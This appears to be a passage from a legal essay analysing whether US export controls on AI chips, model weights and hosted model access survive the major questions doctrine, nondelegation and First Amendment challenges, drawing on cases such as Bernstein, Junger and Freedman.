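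The government has a good reply on chips. The 1977 law did not mention tariffs, but Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act to control exports and named licenses as a way to do it. A challenger would have to attack the country caps instead, and could cite a warning in Kavanaugh's dissent. He asked how the Court could distinguish tariffs from import quotas, which may matter even more to the economy. A cap on chips is a kind of export quota. But Roberts was mainly concerned with Congress's control over taxes, and a quota raises no revenue.

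The caps covered enough trade that a court could call the rule a major question. If an H100 costs about $30,000, one country's allowance of 50,000 was worth $1.5 billion, and the allowances of 100 countries would have been worth $150 billion. That is more than the nearly $50 billion at stake in the Supreme Court's 2021 decision against a ban on evictions, but much less than the amount at stake in the student debt case. The court could still uphold the rule because the statute grants the licensing power so explicitly.

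The doctrine is more useful against the order on hosted models. Commerce restricted only two products, for eighteen days, but courts consider how much power an agency claims as well as how much it has used. If a customer's question to a model counts as an export, Commerce could decide which foreigners may use any American AI service, and perhaps any other online software. Congress would probably have said so if it had meant to give BIS that power.

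A challenger should still start by arguing that the ordinary meaning of "export" doesn't cover remote use. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might accept that argument without relying on the major questions doctrine, and Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context. The government would have much more trouble if the Court accepted that reading of "export" than if it had to settle how the doctrine works in foreign affairs.

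### Did Congress give away too much power?

The nondelegation doctrine applies even when Congress has been clear. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law, but it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935, and a challenge to export controls would be especially hard to win.

#### The Bulgarian disc equipment

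Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, negotiated with a Dutch company to buy equipment for making computer discs, which the company got from an American supplier. The equipment was on the Commerce Department's control list and went to Bulgaria without a license. Prosecutors charged Bozarov in 1983, and he was arrested years later when he arrived in San Francisco to host a trade delegation.

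A trial judge dismissed the charges against Bozarov, reasoning that Congress had given Commerce the power to make law while barring courts from checking whether Commerce exceeded that power. On appeal, Bozarov argued that Congress must provide an intelligible principle so that courts can enforce it. The government answered that the principle also guides officials and lets Congress see whether they are following its wishes. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government and reversed, noting that the Supreme Court had upheld other statutes that limited judicial review.

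Bozarov's best support was a 1991 opinion in which two Supreme Court justices said that people need a chance to challenge an official's rules in court when breaking them is a crime. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because Congress had created the crime of exporting without a license, and the Secretary only decided which goods needed one. The court also relied on the foreign policy setting and on the fact that courts could still hear some claims despite the bar on judicial review.

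#### Is the 2018 Act looser?

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* and the 2018 Act share their central test. In 1979, Congress was concerned with exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, and it used almost the same words in section 4811(1) of the 2018 Act.

The 1979 law gave Commerce more detailed instructions than the 2018 Act does. The Secretary had to determine whether foreign companies sold similar goods, review the control list periodically and report to Congress on the items being monitored. An exporter could also sue if Commerce missed its deadline for deciding an application. In 2018, Congress asked the Secretary to set up a process for assessing foreign supply, but it did not repeat the right to sue over delay. It also added more goals, such as human rights and technological leadership, and the power to take other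 necessary actions.

The 2018 Act's competing goals leave BIS a lot of discretion, despite the strict-sounding wording of its necessity test and its "all of the objectives" clause. The Act therefore probably guides officials a little less closely than the 1979 law did, but still closely enough to satisfy the courts.

Older export cases support that conclusion. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President stop arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. More recently, a federal appeals court in New York upheld the main law on weapons exports, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Affirms Constitutionality of Arms Export Control Act*. In his dissent in the tariff case, Thomas cited still older examples, including a 1794 law that let the President stop ships from leaving American ports whenever he thought public safety required it, while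 Congress was not in session.

Gorsuch reads *Curtiss-Wright* more narrowly. He points out that Congress in that case had limited the President to one class of goods and two countries, and required him to find that a ban might help restore peace. The 2018 Act covers every kind of item and every country. If more justices adopted his view, the Act would be harder to defend, but a challenger would have to persuade them to change the law.

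The delegation argument may be more useful as a reason to read the Act narrowly than as a reason to strike it down. Congress has decided what BIS may license if "item" and "export" have fixed meanings, but it has decided much less if BIS can stretch those terms to cover any useful service a foreigner can reach online. A court could avoid this delegation problem by holding that remote use is not an export.

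### Is a model speech?

Courts have already considered how the First Amendment applies to software, and most of the important cases arose from export controls.

#### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written, even to post the source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to share scientific ideas, and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that appeals within the agency had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get meaningful review in court. It did not decide whether object code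 is also speech.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, BIS relaxed its rules in January 2000 and let people post most encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. A trial judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it did not plan to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

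Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

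The Sixth Circuit also recognized that code makes computers do things, so it applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, the government can restrict code to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back because BIS had changed its rules, and never decided whether the old ones were valid. *Junger* is still precedent, unlike the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

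#### The gun files

In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed weapons export. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, refused to block the government while the case continued. Two judges thought the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss of speech, and they did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. The third judge dissented and called the government's action a prior restraint.

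The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a judge in Seattle set aside the policy change in 2019. The government then moved export control of many guns from the State Department to Commerce, and BIS wrote a rule covering certain gun files posted online. States challenged that transfer too, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2021 because Congress had barred review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The federal litigation ended with the files under BIS's control, and no appeals court had decided whether that control violates the First Amendment.

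#### Weights compared with source code

*Junger* protects source code because programmers can read it and learn from it. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), law professor Alan Rozenshtein centers his argument on the fact that nobody reads model weights this way. He regards weights mainly as instructions for machines, while people use source code to express ideas to each other.

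Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the same reasoning to limits on sending weights. It argues that such limits target what weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have upheld similar limits even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

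Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view. It argues that language models are closer to books than to machine parts and deserve the strongest First Amendment protection, because developers make them from human expression and design them to produce more of it.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves. A developer makes many expressive choices in training a model, such as how it should answer a political question, but a recipient learns about those choices by running the model, not by reading the numbers. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but that alone doesn't make the weights speech. Biologists also learn a great deal from viruses, which aren't speech. Still, weights can be part of a scientific exchange when researchers publish them with a paper so that others can check the results, and a court might protect that use.

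Even if weights are speech, BIS could probably justify some controls under the test in *Junger*. Control number 4E091 depended on how much computing a developer had used to train a model, not on the views expressed in its output. BIS would still have to show that it had not restricted much more speech than necessary. That would be easier to show for a control on transfers to the Chinese military than for one covering every country.

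#### Closed weights, open weights and hosted access

A developer has the weakest speech claim when it sends closed weights to a foreign customer, because it is selling a product under a contract that usually keeps the contents secret. The sale is much closer to shipping a machine than to publishing a book. A private exchange of weights between two researchers would be a harder case.

Open weights have a better claim to First Amendment protection because the developer publishes them to everyone, including Americans. BIS has chosen to leave published weights outside its rules, so the issue would arise only if it changed that policy. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An effective control would therefore have to stop publication in advance, and courts are especially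 suspicious of such prior restraints. The rule could also keep an American student from downloading a model at home, since a developer can't easily post a file for Americans only.

Hosted access raises a different issue, because the customer receives text and never sees the weights. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that a model's output is speech rather than conduct. The first of the Lawfare essays replies that output is generally not protected human expression, though it accepts that heavy restrictions on tools for expression could be a problem. A court may not need to decide whether a model can speak, because people use models to write and have their own right to receive information.

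The First Amendment protects only some of the people who might challenge an export control. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a customer in Paris could not bring a First Amendment claim. A French student in Boston could, and so could an American developer that wants to speak to people in Paris.

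The June 2026 order was unusually vulnerable on this ground. Commerce said it was concerned about foreign military intelligence, but it required a license before a foreigner could use either model for any purpose, even writing a poem or a history essay. Courts do give the government latitude on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even legal training for peaceful purposes when it was given to foreign terrorist groups, but that ban covered only work with named groups. An order limited to foreign intelligence agencies, or to answers that help people break into computers, would be much easier to defend.

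So hosted access, which fits the definition of an export worst, probably gives a developer a better speech claim than selling closed weights does.

#### Is a license a prior restraint?

If a court decides that a model or its output is speech, BIS's licensing system has serious problems under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and prove there that the film was not protected speech.

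BIS's procedure is almost the opposite. Review can take months, a presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant, and BIS can refuse a license without going to court. Lutnick's June 12 letter was worse in one respect, because he apparently gave no standard Anthropic could meet to have the restriction lifted.

The government would answer that *Freedman* concerned officials who judged what a film said, while BIS judges what a model can do. That distinction helps only in part, because the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech can omit some *Freedman* safeguards but still needs adequate standards and effective review in court. A developer could bring a constitutional claim under *Webster*, but a court might doubt that this review is effective when the developer can't also challenge a refusal as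 arbitrary.

#### Building the protections in

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. That way, the government would not have to rest the whole system on one disputed legal question.

Under the Supreme Court's cases, protections for a developer who needs a license to publish a model would include clear licensing criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. For example, if BIS thought a model could help people make a biological weapon, it might have two weeks to test the model against a published standard. If it still objected, it would have to show a judge its evidence, in private if the evidence was classified.

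People who regard weights as functional could object that this gives developers rights they don't have. It would also slow the government in an emergency and make it share sensitive evidence with a court. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for open weights, where a mistaken refusal could keep useful research from the public. They are harder to justify for every private sale of closed weights, because such sales have a much weaker claim to protection.

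BIS could adopt clearer criteria and shorter deadlines on its own, but it could not restore ordinary judicial review, which Congress removed in section 4821(a). Fully adopting Vagle's approach would therefore require a new law. Today, a developer refused a license would first have to persuade a judge that its model is speech.
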